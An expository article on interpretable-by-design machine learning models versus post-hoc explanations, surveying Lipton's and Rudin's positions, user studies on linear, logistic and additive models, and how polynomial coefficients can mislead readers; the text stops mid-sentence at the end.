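# Interpretable-by-design models and post-hoc explanation: why transparent formulas can be hard to understand

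## What are interpretable-by-design models and post-hoc explanations?

Machine learning uses recorded examples to find rules for predicting things such as what a house will sell for or whether a patient has flu. An interpretable-by-design model is a rule that a person should be able to understand by reading it, with no separate explanation. The usual alternative is to train a black box, which is a model whose workings its user cannot see or cannot follow, and then use a second method to produce an explanation of it, called a post-hoc explanation.

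Most interpretable-by-design models have a transparent form, meaning that one can write the whole model out as an explicit expression, such as a weighted sum or a short list of rules. A neural network can also be written out this way, but the expression would be very long. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, count a formula as a black box if its owner keeps it secret or if nobody could follow anything so complex, so a model with an explicit formula can still be a black box.

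### Three formulas

The data form a table in which each row is a case, such as one house sale. One column holds the target, the quantity to predict, and the others hold features, the measured properties that serve as inputs. A model is a function of the features that contains adjustable numbers, called coefficients. Fitting the model means choosing coefficients that bring its outputs close to the targets, usually by making the average squared error small.

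Let x₁ be the floor area of a house in square metres and x₂ its age in years. An invented linear model for the price, in thousands of euros, might be:

price = 50 + 3x₁ − 2x₂

For a 20-year-old house of 100 square metres, the predicted price is 50 + 300 − 40 = 310. Each extra square metre adds 3, whatever the house's age. Even in this simple formula, the 50 is hard to make sense of, because it is the price of a brand-new house with no floor area.

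A second-order polynomial adds the square of each feature and the product of each pair:

price = 50 + 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.01x₁² + 0.03x₂² − 0.02x₁x₂

The last term is an interaction, which means that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. An extra square metre now adds less in an old house than in a new one, so the 3 in front of x₁ no longer gives the value of that extra metre. A formula of this kind has six terms with two features and 66 terms with ten.

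In both cases somebody chose the shape of the formula beforehand and the data settled only the numbers. Symbolic regression searches for the shape as well. Its best-known method is genetic programming, which starts from a population of random expressions, scores each against the data, keeps the better ones, swaps pieces between them, makes random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, give an example of the kind of expression that such a search handles. They generated it at random for a survey and did not fit it to data, so its x₁ and x₂ are bare numbers:

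(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

Genetic programming usually stores a formula as an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends:

```
             ÷
          /     \
         +       cos
       /   \      |
      ×     1     −
     / \         / \
    5   x₁     x₂   3.14
```

The tree has ten nodes: five operations, two variables and three constants. This count, called the expression size, is the usual but rough proxy for complexity. The linear house formula has nine nodes, yet hardly anyone would call the two equally easy to understand. Evolved formulas also don't stay this small by themselves. *Less is More* (Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues, 2022) points to several algorithms whose formulas average more than 100 components on a large benchmark.

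### Explanations made afterwards

A surrogate model is a simple model that an analyst fits to the outputs of a black box instead of to the real targets. The analyst runs many cases through the black box and fits a simple model to the results, such as a small linear model or a decision tree (a branching sequence of yes-or-no questions). The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and its linear approximation depended on race. Rudin (2018) objected in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this doesn't show whether COMPAS itself depends on race. Engineers use "surrogate" differently, to mean a fast emulator of a slow computer simulation, which is often a black box itself (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable and Explainable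 Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*).

Feature attributions are narrower, giving each feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the black box, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

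*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a given prediction and the model's average prediction among the features, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. A feature's share is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. For a linear model with independent features, this share is the feature's coefficient times its value minus its mean.

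Post-hoc explanations can also be written in words. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and another turns the first model's internal state into sentences. The researchers had trained the second model on human players' explanations, so it produced what a player would say, whether or not that was why the first model acted. Such texts are now usually called rationales, and according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models write most of them.

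None of these methods changes the black box's accuracy, which is a large part of their appeal. Their weakness is that an explanation can sound reasonable without being faithful, that is, without matching what the model computes.

### Lipton's warning and Rudin's condition

Lipton complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation, then divided transparency into that of the whole model, its parts, and its training procedure.

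A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and coefficients and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is a judgement, but Lipton thinks human capacity is limited enough to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. A decision tree can have hundreds of nodes while each prediction follows only a short path through it, so a person may be able to work through any single prediction without being able to hold the whole model in mind.

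Decomposability means that each input, parameter and partial calculation has its own meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Models with anonymous or heavily processed features lack this property. Lipton distrusts it even where it seems to hold, because the coefficient that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

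Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. For a linear model, one can prove that fitting converges to a unique solution. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Genetic programming also does badly by this standard because it is a random search that may return a different formula on every run, even when each formula is readable.

No family of models passes these tests automatically. Lipton warns that even the usual examples of interpretable models could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network if the linear model has very many features, the rule list is unwieldy or the decision tree is deep. He adds that linear models often need elaborate hand-made features to match a deep network, and their coefficients, though easy to look up, then belong to quantities that mean little to anyone. Ribeiro and colleagues, whose LIME method uses linear models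 as explanations, likewise write that a linear model "may or may not be interpretable", because no user can be expected to see why a prediction was made when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, parole and medical treatment, should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations. An explanation, as the term is commonly used, is in her view a separate model that imitates the black box. If it imitated the black box perfectly, it could replace it, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case in ten.

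Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data are tables of meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. Because of such cases, Rudin suggests a law against deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

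The title of her paper leaves out a condition that matters a good deal. An interpretable model in her sense is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. For tables of data the constraint is often sparsity, meaning few terms, and she appeals to the old psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. She complains that standard tree-building algorithms may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Her remedy is to make size part of the fitting, by searching for the model that minimises

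share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ is the price of one more term. With λ at 0.01, a term earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin and colleagues later generalised this to penalties other than size, and conceded that a model found in this way may still not be interpretable enough to use.

Rudin would reject the models that Lipton warns against. A rule list with 200 conditions fails both their standards, while a list with three easily passes Lipton's test of simulatability. Both distrust explanations that merely persuade, and Lipton fears that people will, deliberately or not, optimise explanations to be plausible but misleading. Even Lundberg and Lee, whose SHAP tool explains black boxes, write that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

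Lipton and Rudin's remaining disagreement depends on how well particular models do on particular tasks. Lipton thinks that demanding transparency can mean giving up predictive power on complex tasks, and he would accept a post-hoc method if its proponents set a clear objective and showed that the method meets it. Rudin had not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Neither supports the idea that people understand a formula just because it is a formula.

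### The terms in 2026

Researchers still use Lipton's terms, though the meanings have shifted somewhat. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real data sets and gave each method one of Lipton's three labels.

| Label | Methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Decision trees, symbolic regression | A person can inspect the whole model and calculate its output |
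| Decomposable | Linear and polynomial regression, additive models (mainly sums of one curve per feature) | A person can study each weight or curve separately |
| Algorithmically transparent | Nearest neighbours (prediction from the most similar stored cases), naive Bayes (probabilities combined as if the features were independent) | The route from input to output follows open mathematical rules |

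The last row departs from Lipton, who meant the training procedure, not the route from input to output. A more serious problem is that the labels describe methods, while people have to read individual fitted models. Symbolic regression counts as simulatable because the search favours short formulas. The formulas it selected in this comparison did stay small, but the settings allowed maximum sizes from 15 to 70. Polynomial regression counts as decomposable, although Billa and colleagues observe that it becomes less transparent as the number of terms grows rapidly. They used polynomials up to third order, which with ten features have 286 terms before the fitting discards any. They did not try to measure interpretability because there is no generally accepted measure.

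Other writers use these terms differently. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as levels, so a simulatable model is by definition also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This fits poorly with Lipton's definitions, because anyone with a calculator can work out the ten-node formula even though its inputs don't represent anything. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* uses simulatability as a test of how much explanations help an observer predict a model's outputs.

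The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" also have no settled definitions. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some hold that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and others use the words interchangeably. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, define interpretability relative to a particular user with limited powers of computation. They note that a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and" can be well defined and still be more than any human can process.

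### Seeing, computing and understanding

Much of this confusion clears up if one asks what a person can actually do with a formula.

Seeing a model's formula means having the whole expression in view, which requires a transparent form and an owner willing to show it. COMPAS can't be seen in this way because it is a trade secret. Rudin judges from its documentation that it would otherwise be interpretable.

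Computing with a formula means putting in numbers and getting the output, which is Lipton's simulatability. One question in the survey by Virgolin and colleagues asked respondents to pick the output of the ten-node formula from four possible answers, given x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is very nearly −1, so the answer is −41.

Understanding the formula means knowing how it behaves without working out each case, including which way and how far the output moves when an input changes, under what circumstances, and where the formula breaks down. Somebody who correctly answered −41 may not know that the cosine passes through zero near x₂ = 4.71, so that the output grows without limit as x₂ approaches that point and has the opposite sign on the other side. They may also not have noticed that adding one to x₁ lowers the output by 5 when x₂ is 6.28 but raises it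 by 5 when x₂ is 3.14. Whether a given reader understands this much is, as Zhong puts it, "an empirical question, not an automatic consequence of making model information visible".

The same survey also asked about behaviour. One question showed the formula 5√sin(x − 3.14) and asked whether it is bounded and whether it is always defined as x runs from −1 to 1. It is bounded, but for positive x the sine is negative and the square root does not exist, so the formula has no output for about half the interval. Virgolin and colleagues classed such questions as decomposability, although they concern how the whole formula behaves as one variable changes. Some of their simulatability questions asked people to pick out the right graph, which also concerns behaviour. A simulatability score can therefore mix computing with understanding, and interpreting it requires looking at what the participants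 did.

People can also understand something about a model without computing its predictions. Working out a prediction by hand from a linear model with 5,000 features is impractical, but anyone can look up one coefficient and know how much the output changes when that feature alone increases by one.

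## Can people work out what a small linear or logistic model will do?

People who see the coefficients of a linear model with two features predict its outputs better than people who don't, but when there are eight coefficients, people who see them do worse. A logistic model turns the weighted sum into a probability, and even practitioners rarely work out how much that probability will change when an input changes. Seeing the coefficients can also make people less likely to notice that a prediction is badly wrong.

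### Predicting apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. They reasoned that nobody can measure interpretability directly, so a researcher can only change something about a model, such as the number of features, and measure what people then do.

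The participants were members of the public whom the researchers recruited online. They estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. Everybody saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its prediction. The two-feature model was:

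price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The two-feature model explained 82% of the variation in prices. For the eight-feature model, the researchers kept its intercept and two coefficients and fitted only the other six coefficients. They then chose ordinary apartments for which both models made the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000. All four groups therefore saw the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

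The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a fifth group with no model. They practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The averages for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve were:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the prediction | Error of own estimate |
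|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The first column measures simulatability, which was clearly highest for the short visible formula, though the margin is less impressive than it looks. The instructions explained the sum in plain English, and anyone who did it correctly would have missed by at most $50,000 because of the rounding. The average miss was $132,000, on apartments that sold for an average of $1.2 million, so many participants must have guessed or miscalculated.

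People who were shown the eight-feature formula guessed the model's predictions less accurately than people who had only the ten practice examples to go on. Yet the formula takes only eight multiplications and a few additions, which is surely a reasonable amount of work by Lipton's standard of simulatability. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result held up in their second experiment. People may also have been puzzled that the model subtracted money for each additional room. It did so because bedrooms and bathrooms already accounted for most of what extra rooms were worth.

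The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The pattern was almost the same. Errors in guessing the model's prediction were $12,000 with two coefficients and $26,000 with eight when the coefficients were visible, and $20,000 and $22,000 when they were hidden.

### Following the model and missing its mistakes

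Being better able to simulate the model did not lead people to use it more. The second column of the table shows how far they departed from its predictions, and the researchers found no significant difference in this between the short visible formula and the hidden eight-feature one. People with any model did much better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They didn't act on that confidence, and the difference disappeared in the second experiment.

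Participants could see six facts that the two-feature model ignored, and nobody told them that adding these facts would hardly improve its accuracy. Some may therefore have departed from the model's predictions, which would hide any trust they gained from seeing its coefficients.

The last two of the twelve apartments were unusual. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The short formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high, because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom however small the apartment is. People who could see the coefficients corrected for this error least, although the researchers had expected them to correct for it most. The two groups with visible coefficients gave average estimates of $1.48 million and $1.38 million, against $1.36 million and $1.25 million in the two groups with hidden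 ones.

The invented apartment had no true price, so this result shows only how closely people followed the model. The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. All four groups given a model made larger errors on it than the group without one, and showing people the coefficients increased the errors further. Both examples rely on the same bathroom coefficient, so the evidence covers only one kind of mistake.

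### Why the third experiment came out differently

The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, used another measure of how far people follow advice. Weight of advice is the distance that a person moves after seeing the prediction, divided by the distance they could have moved:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and changes to $900,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. This weight again did not differ significantly between people with the short visible formula and people with the hidden eight-feature one. But this time the people who saw the coefficients were as good as the others at correcting the model's large mistakes.

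The researchers collected first estimates for all twelve apartments before introducing the model, so that it could not influence those estimates. In an earlier small trial, people had seen the model after each first estimate, and those shown the short formula had begun to make first estimates close to the model's predictions, presumably because they had learned its two coefficients. This is some evidence that people can learn a very small formula by using it.

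Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why the order mattered. In the earlier experiments, people set their final price while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who could see the short formula guessed well, so when the model's prediction was much too high, their guess was too, and they may have stayed close to it. In the third experiment, people were looking at their own first estimate instead. The second reason is information overload. Coefficients on the screen can distract people from the facts about the apartment, but people who have already priced it have probably noticed the third bathroom.

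The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, tested these ideas using only the two-feature model. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, which removed the misleading number. Half the participants saw a message flagging the unusual apartments as possible outliers.

| Apartment | Model's prediction | Message | Estimate, visible coefficients | Estimate, hidden coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
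| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | about $1.5m | No | $1.43m | $1.32m |
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | about $1.5m | Yes | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | about $1.1m | No | $1.03m | $0.92m |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | about $1.1m | Yes | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without the message, people who could see the coefficients again followed the model's mistakes more closely, so the guessing step cannot fully explain this effect. With the message, the remaining differences were not significant, which fits the idea that people had overlooked the odd combination of features. The message also helped people who could not see the coefficients.

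It is less certain that "overload" is the right word. Two coefficients and a constant don't give people much information, and the researchers did not record what people looked at or thought about. Seeing the sum might also make its result look justified, and the experiment can't separate that effect from distraction. In either case, the researchers' proposals are sensible. They suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hiding the coefficients until somebody asks for them.

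### A logistic model on a worksheet

Many models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a borrower will default. Logistic regression does this in two steps. It computes a weighted sum of the features, z, exactly as a linear model does, and then turns it into a probability p with an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probability approaches 0 when z is very negative, equals 0.5 when z is 0, and approaches 1 when z is large.

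Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people can carry out these steps when given instructions. Their 1,000 participants each worked through a logistic model, a decision tree and a small neural network with three hidden units. The features were labelled with meaningless letters so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For the logistic model, a worksheet told people to multiply each input by its coefficient, add the results and a constant, and paste the total into a formula for a search engine to calculate. They had to answer yes if the result was above 0.5. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer.

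They analysed the 930 people who passed a simple addition question and said that they had done their best.

| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would get half of the single answers right. If everybody either knew the answer or tossed a coin, 64% correct would mean that only about 27% knew it, compared with 54% for the decision tree. On the first input, people did not do significantly better with the logistic model than with the neural network, whose worksheet was a longer version of the logistic model's. They did better with the logistic model only when the input changed.

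The S-curve may not have caused these errors. People could have answered without the last step, since p is above 0.5 exactly when the total, z, is above 0. The researchers reported only whether answers were right and how long they took, so it is unclear which step went wrong. Friedler and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction, and found that people took longer and made more errors as the count rose. This supports using a formula's size to measure how hard it is to compute with, but not how hard it is to understand.

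### One coefficient, different effects

The S-curve matters when someone asks how much a probability will change. In a linear model, a feature's coefficient is the change in the output when the feature rises by one. In a logistic model, it is the change in z, the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). Few people think in odds, and even fewer think in log-odds. If the coefficient is ln 5, about 1.61, raising the feature by one multiplies the odds by five.

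*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) works through this coefficient for two invented people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a risk of 0.10, so her odds are 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. One more unit of the feature multiplies her odds by five, to 0.556, which makes her new risk 0.556 / 1.556 = 0.357. Bob starts with a risk of 0.25. His odds rise from 0.333 to 1.667, and his risk rises to 0.625. The same one-unit increase adds 0.257 to Alice's risk and 0.375 to Bob's. If the cut-off for "high risk" is 0.5, only Bob moves above it. For someone who starts at 0.90, the same increase adds only 0.078.

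The coefficient is visible, and its sign correctly shows that risk goes up. But the size of the increase depends on the person's starting risk, and therefore on all the other features, even though the formula for z has no interaction terms.

To test whether practitioners can predict what a logistic model will do, Dervovic and colleagues sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their firm, JP Morgan. Of the 46 who responded, they analysed the 36 who had completed the training examples successfully and answered enough of the questions. Each of six test scenarios showed a logistic model with two features and a simplified version of it, along with the coefficients of both, an input and the resulting outputs. Respondents had to say whether each output would rise or fall when one feature changed by a stated amount, and by roughly how much, choosing from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and "don't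 know".

Respondents did slightly better with the simplified model on questions about direction, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.16 for its advantage in the share of correct answers. This gap is probably small because the sign of the coefficient gives the direction in both models. On questions about magnitude, the interval was 0.23 to 0.50. Most answers to these questions were correct for the simplified models, while for the logistic models the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and few were correct.

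These were people who build models for a living, and the researchers had already dropped those who failed the training examples. But the result is still weaker than it first appears, because the sample was small and the survey didn't say what kind of model the coefficients belonged to. Respondents had to infer the rule from three training scenarios, and a straight line is much easier to guess than an S-curve. Somebody who knew that the model was logistic could have looked up the formula and used a calculator. The survey does show that a list of coefficients is not enough without the formula they go into, and banks and public bodies could easily publish models as coefficients alone.

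### Replacing the curve with a clipped line

The simplified version is what Dervovic and colleagues call a linearised additive model. It takes the trained model's z and replaces the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1:

output = 0.5 + z / 5.2, cut off below 0 and above 1

The number 5.2 is the same for every model. The researchers proved that it gives the closest fit to the S-curve, measured by squared error, that is possible with three straight pieces. Dividing an existing model's coefficients by 5.2 turns them into changes in probability without retraining, so a coefficient of ln 5 becomes 0.310.

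The paper adds this step to Alice's 0.10 and Bob's 0.25, which gives 0.41 and 0.56. That is a shortcut, because the simplified model also gives them slightly different risks to begin with. Working from z gives:

| Logistic risk before | Logistic risk after | Clipped line before | Clipped line after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.357 | 0.077 | 0.387 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.289 | 0.598 |
| 0.90 | 0.978 | 0.923 | 1 |

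In the first two rows, the output of the clipped line rises by 0.31, which matches the new coefficient. In the last row, it rises by less than 0.08 before reaching its maximum, so the coefficient can't simply be read as the change in output near the ends. With a cut-off of 0.5, both versions classify everyone the same way, since both give 0.5 when z is 0.

The drawback of linearising a logistic model is that every risk below about 7% becomes 0 and every risk above about 93% becomes 1. On public credit and bankruptcy data, linearising did little harm by the usual average measures. The probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one typically fell by 0.003 or less, and predicted risks matched actual frequencies only slightly less well.

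Averages like these can hide a serious problem. On data from the loan company Lending Club, about 80% of the predictions of two linearised models came out as exactly 0 or 1. Such a model would give borrowers with a 1% risk and a 6% risk the same risk of zero, so a lender who would charge them different interest rates couldn't use it. Dervovic and colleagues suggest cutting off predictions just short of 0 and 1, or making the line less steep, which keeps more cases off the ends but fits the S-curve less well. The method is therefore a good choice when the interesting cases have probabilities near the middle of the range, but not when most of them are rare events.

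### The same model as points or as rules

The way a model is written can change how people read it, even when its outputs stay the same. Suppose a model gives two points for condition A and one point each for B and C, and predicts yes at three points or more. A logical rule can express exactly the same model: yes if A and B, or if A and C. Logicians call this layout disjunctive normal form. Both versions are transparent and short.

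*What do we even know about interpretability?* (Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, 2024) compared how people used the same model written as a score and as rules. People relied more on the score but made more serious errors with it. When the researchers gave the score non-integer coefficients to make it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules. Since the model was identical throughout, the difference must come from the notation. The easy whole-number score seems to have encouraged people to follow the model without checking it. If so, rounding coefficients to make them readable, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did, could also make people less likely to check the model.

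Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, compared interpretable models with a black box, accounting for people's prior beliefs. Interpretable models could lead people to rely on the prediction more than the available information justified. The degree of overreliance varied, even among models that the researchers considered equally interpretable. This agrees with the apartment experiments, where seeing the coefficients kept people closer to a bad prediction in unusual cases.

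### Doctors reading curves

In an additive model, people read curves instead of coefficients. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, asked twelve doctors at a German university hospital to review such a model as if it were going to be used on patients. The model predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, and consisted of 34 curves for single features and 34 coloured maps for pairs of features. Such a review is meant to catch relationships that hold in the data but would be dangerous to act on. The researchers mention an earlier model that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

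The doctors worked through eight of the 68 graphs. They read off values correctly 91% of the time. They also judged statements about the shape of each graph, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than one of 30, and got 83% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They typically said they felt certain they understood the graphs. Straight-line relationships helped them understand, while jagged curves, faint colours and odd values at the extremes made it harder.

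These results are much better than the ones for logistic coefficients, but the task was easier. The graphs showed contributions to the log-odds, and the doctors didn't have to add up 68 of them and convert the total into a patient's probability of dying. They showed that they could understand the model's parts, which is close to Lipton's decomposability. But the model had one curve for the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, and separate curves for the components of that score, so reading any one of these curves alone is misleading.

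The doctors also agreed barely more than chance would predict about which graphs to keep in the model, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute this to different standards of proof, as some doctors kept only what matched their medical knowledge, while others were willing to keep more and treat the output with caution. With only twelve people and eight graphs, the study can't show how common such disagreement is. Still, a hospital that relies on doctors to remove bad parts of a model would need a way to decide whose judgement to follow.

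*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing a model's curves makes people more willing to use it. In the experiment, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, with an additive model of six features available to help. It replicated an older study about letting people adjust a model's predictions, and added a comparison between visible and hidden curves. Among those who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% chose it after seeing the curves and 60.2% without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. Letting people adjust the prediction by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

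People who had seen the curves also made slightly smaller errors, 108.8 bicycles on average against 115.9, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculated they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. Their result is therefore consistent with a small benefit and is evidence against a large one. Participants saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone had studied the curves.

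### Experts, practice and purpose

Most of these participants were members of the public who spent less than an hour on a task they would never do again. Professionals might do better, but the survey at JP Morgan and a later experiment give little reason to assume so. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a data set and a model. Those with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time as those without and were 17% less accurate. The researchers explain this by saying that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough, and that a helpful-looking display leads them to settle sooner. None of these experiments tested the effect of long practice, and a loan officer who used the same two coefficients every day might well come to know them by heart.

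Predicting a model's output is only an indirect measure of understanding it. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model were among the worst at seeing where it went wrong. Someone may also understand a model without calculating its predictions, for example by knowing that it adds $350,000 for each bathroom and finding that absurd. The same caution applies to the survey of nonlinear formulas by Virgolin and colleagues. A prediction test also doesn't show whether anyone can interpret a coefficient whose value depends on where another feature's scale starts.

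Some uses of a visible formula don't require predicting its output. A court can check that a model leaves out race, and an engineer can look for a coefficient that makes no sense. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their experiments, they read the two-feature formula and saw that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, so they invented the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

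## What do the coefficients of a low-order polynomial tell a reader?

A polynomial can be harder to read than it looks because most of its coefficients depend on where each variable's zero lies. A reader who takes the coefficient of x₁ for the effect of x₁ can get even the direction wrong. A quadratic in two or three variables can still be quite readable if somebody centres the inputs and plots the effects.

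The habit of reading coefficients one at a time comes from linear models, where one term can change while the others stay the same. In a polynomial, raising x₁ also changes x₁² and x₁x₂. In the invented quadratic for house prices, the coefficient of floor area is 3, but for a 20-year-old house of 100 square metres, one more square metre adds about 4.6 to the predicted price.

### How many terms there are

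The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats, so x₁²x₂ has degree 3. A full polynomial of degree k in d variables has C(d + k, k) terms, the number of ways to choose k objects from d + k. A full polynomial of degree 2 in ten variables therefore has 66 terms: a constant, ten single variables, ten squares, and 45 products of two different variables.

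| Variables | Degree | Terms | Terms containing x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 66 | 11 |
| 10 | 3 | 286 | 66 |
| 20 | 3 | 1,771 | 231 |

The last column matters most to a reader because the effect of x₁ depends on all the coefficients counted there. In a linear model, the effect depends on one coefficient, however many variables there are. With ten variables and degree 3, it depends on 66, and a reader who knew all 66 would still need the values of the ten variables to calculate the effect.

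Fitting methods can drop most of a polynomial's terms and still leave thousands. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, trained a polynomial classifier called SPAM to identify bird species from 278 yes-or-no attributes, such as the shape of the beak. About 6% of the possible pairwise interactions were enough for competitive accuracy, but 278 attributes form 38,503 pairs, so about 2,300 interactions remained. SPAM also stores its second-degree part as a sum of squared weighted sums, which saves a great deal of memory, but a reader must work out the coefficient of any particular pair.

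### One function with several sets of coefficients

Size isn't the only problem, as a polynomial with four terms shows:

y = 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1

This formula comes from a 2022 symbolic regression competition, which de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*. The organisers generated data from the formula and challenged programs to recover it. They graded it "Easier", the lowest of four levels of difficulty, but the grade refers to how hard the formula is for a search program to recover.

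Collecting the terms that contain x₁ gives (0.4x₂ − 1.5)x₁, so one more unit of x₁ changes the output by 0.4x₂ − 1.5. This change is negative when x₂ is below 3.75 and positive when it is above. Someone used to linear models would see −1.5x₁ and conclude that x₁ lowers the output, but −1.5 is the effect of x₁ only when x₂ is zero. If x₂ were a person's weight, which is never zero, −1.5 would not be the effect of x₁ for anyone.

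Now suppose that someone measures the second variable from 5 instead of from 0, much as one might switch from kelvins to degrees Celsius. Putting x₂ = z + 5 into the formula gives:

y = 0.4x₁z + 0.5x₁ + 2.5z + 13.5

Measuring x₂ from 5 instead of 0 changes the coefficient of x₁ from −1.5 to +0.5 without changing any prediction. Both coefficients are correct, the first for x₂ = 0 and the second for x₂ = 5. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that the model can be rewritten this way for any shift of either variable. A model with a product term therefore has infinitely many possible sets of lower-order coefficients, and these can support contradictory readings.

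A third way to write the function is:

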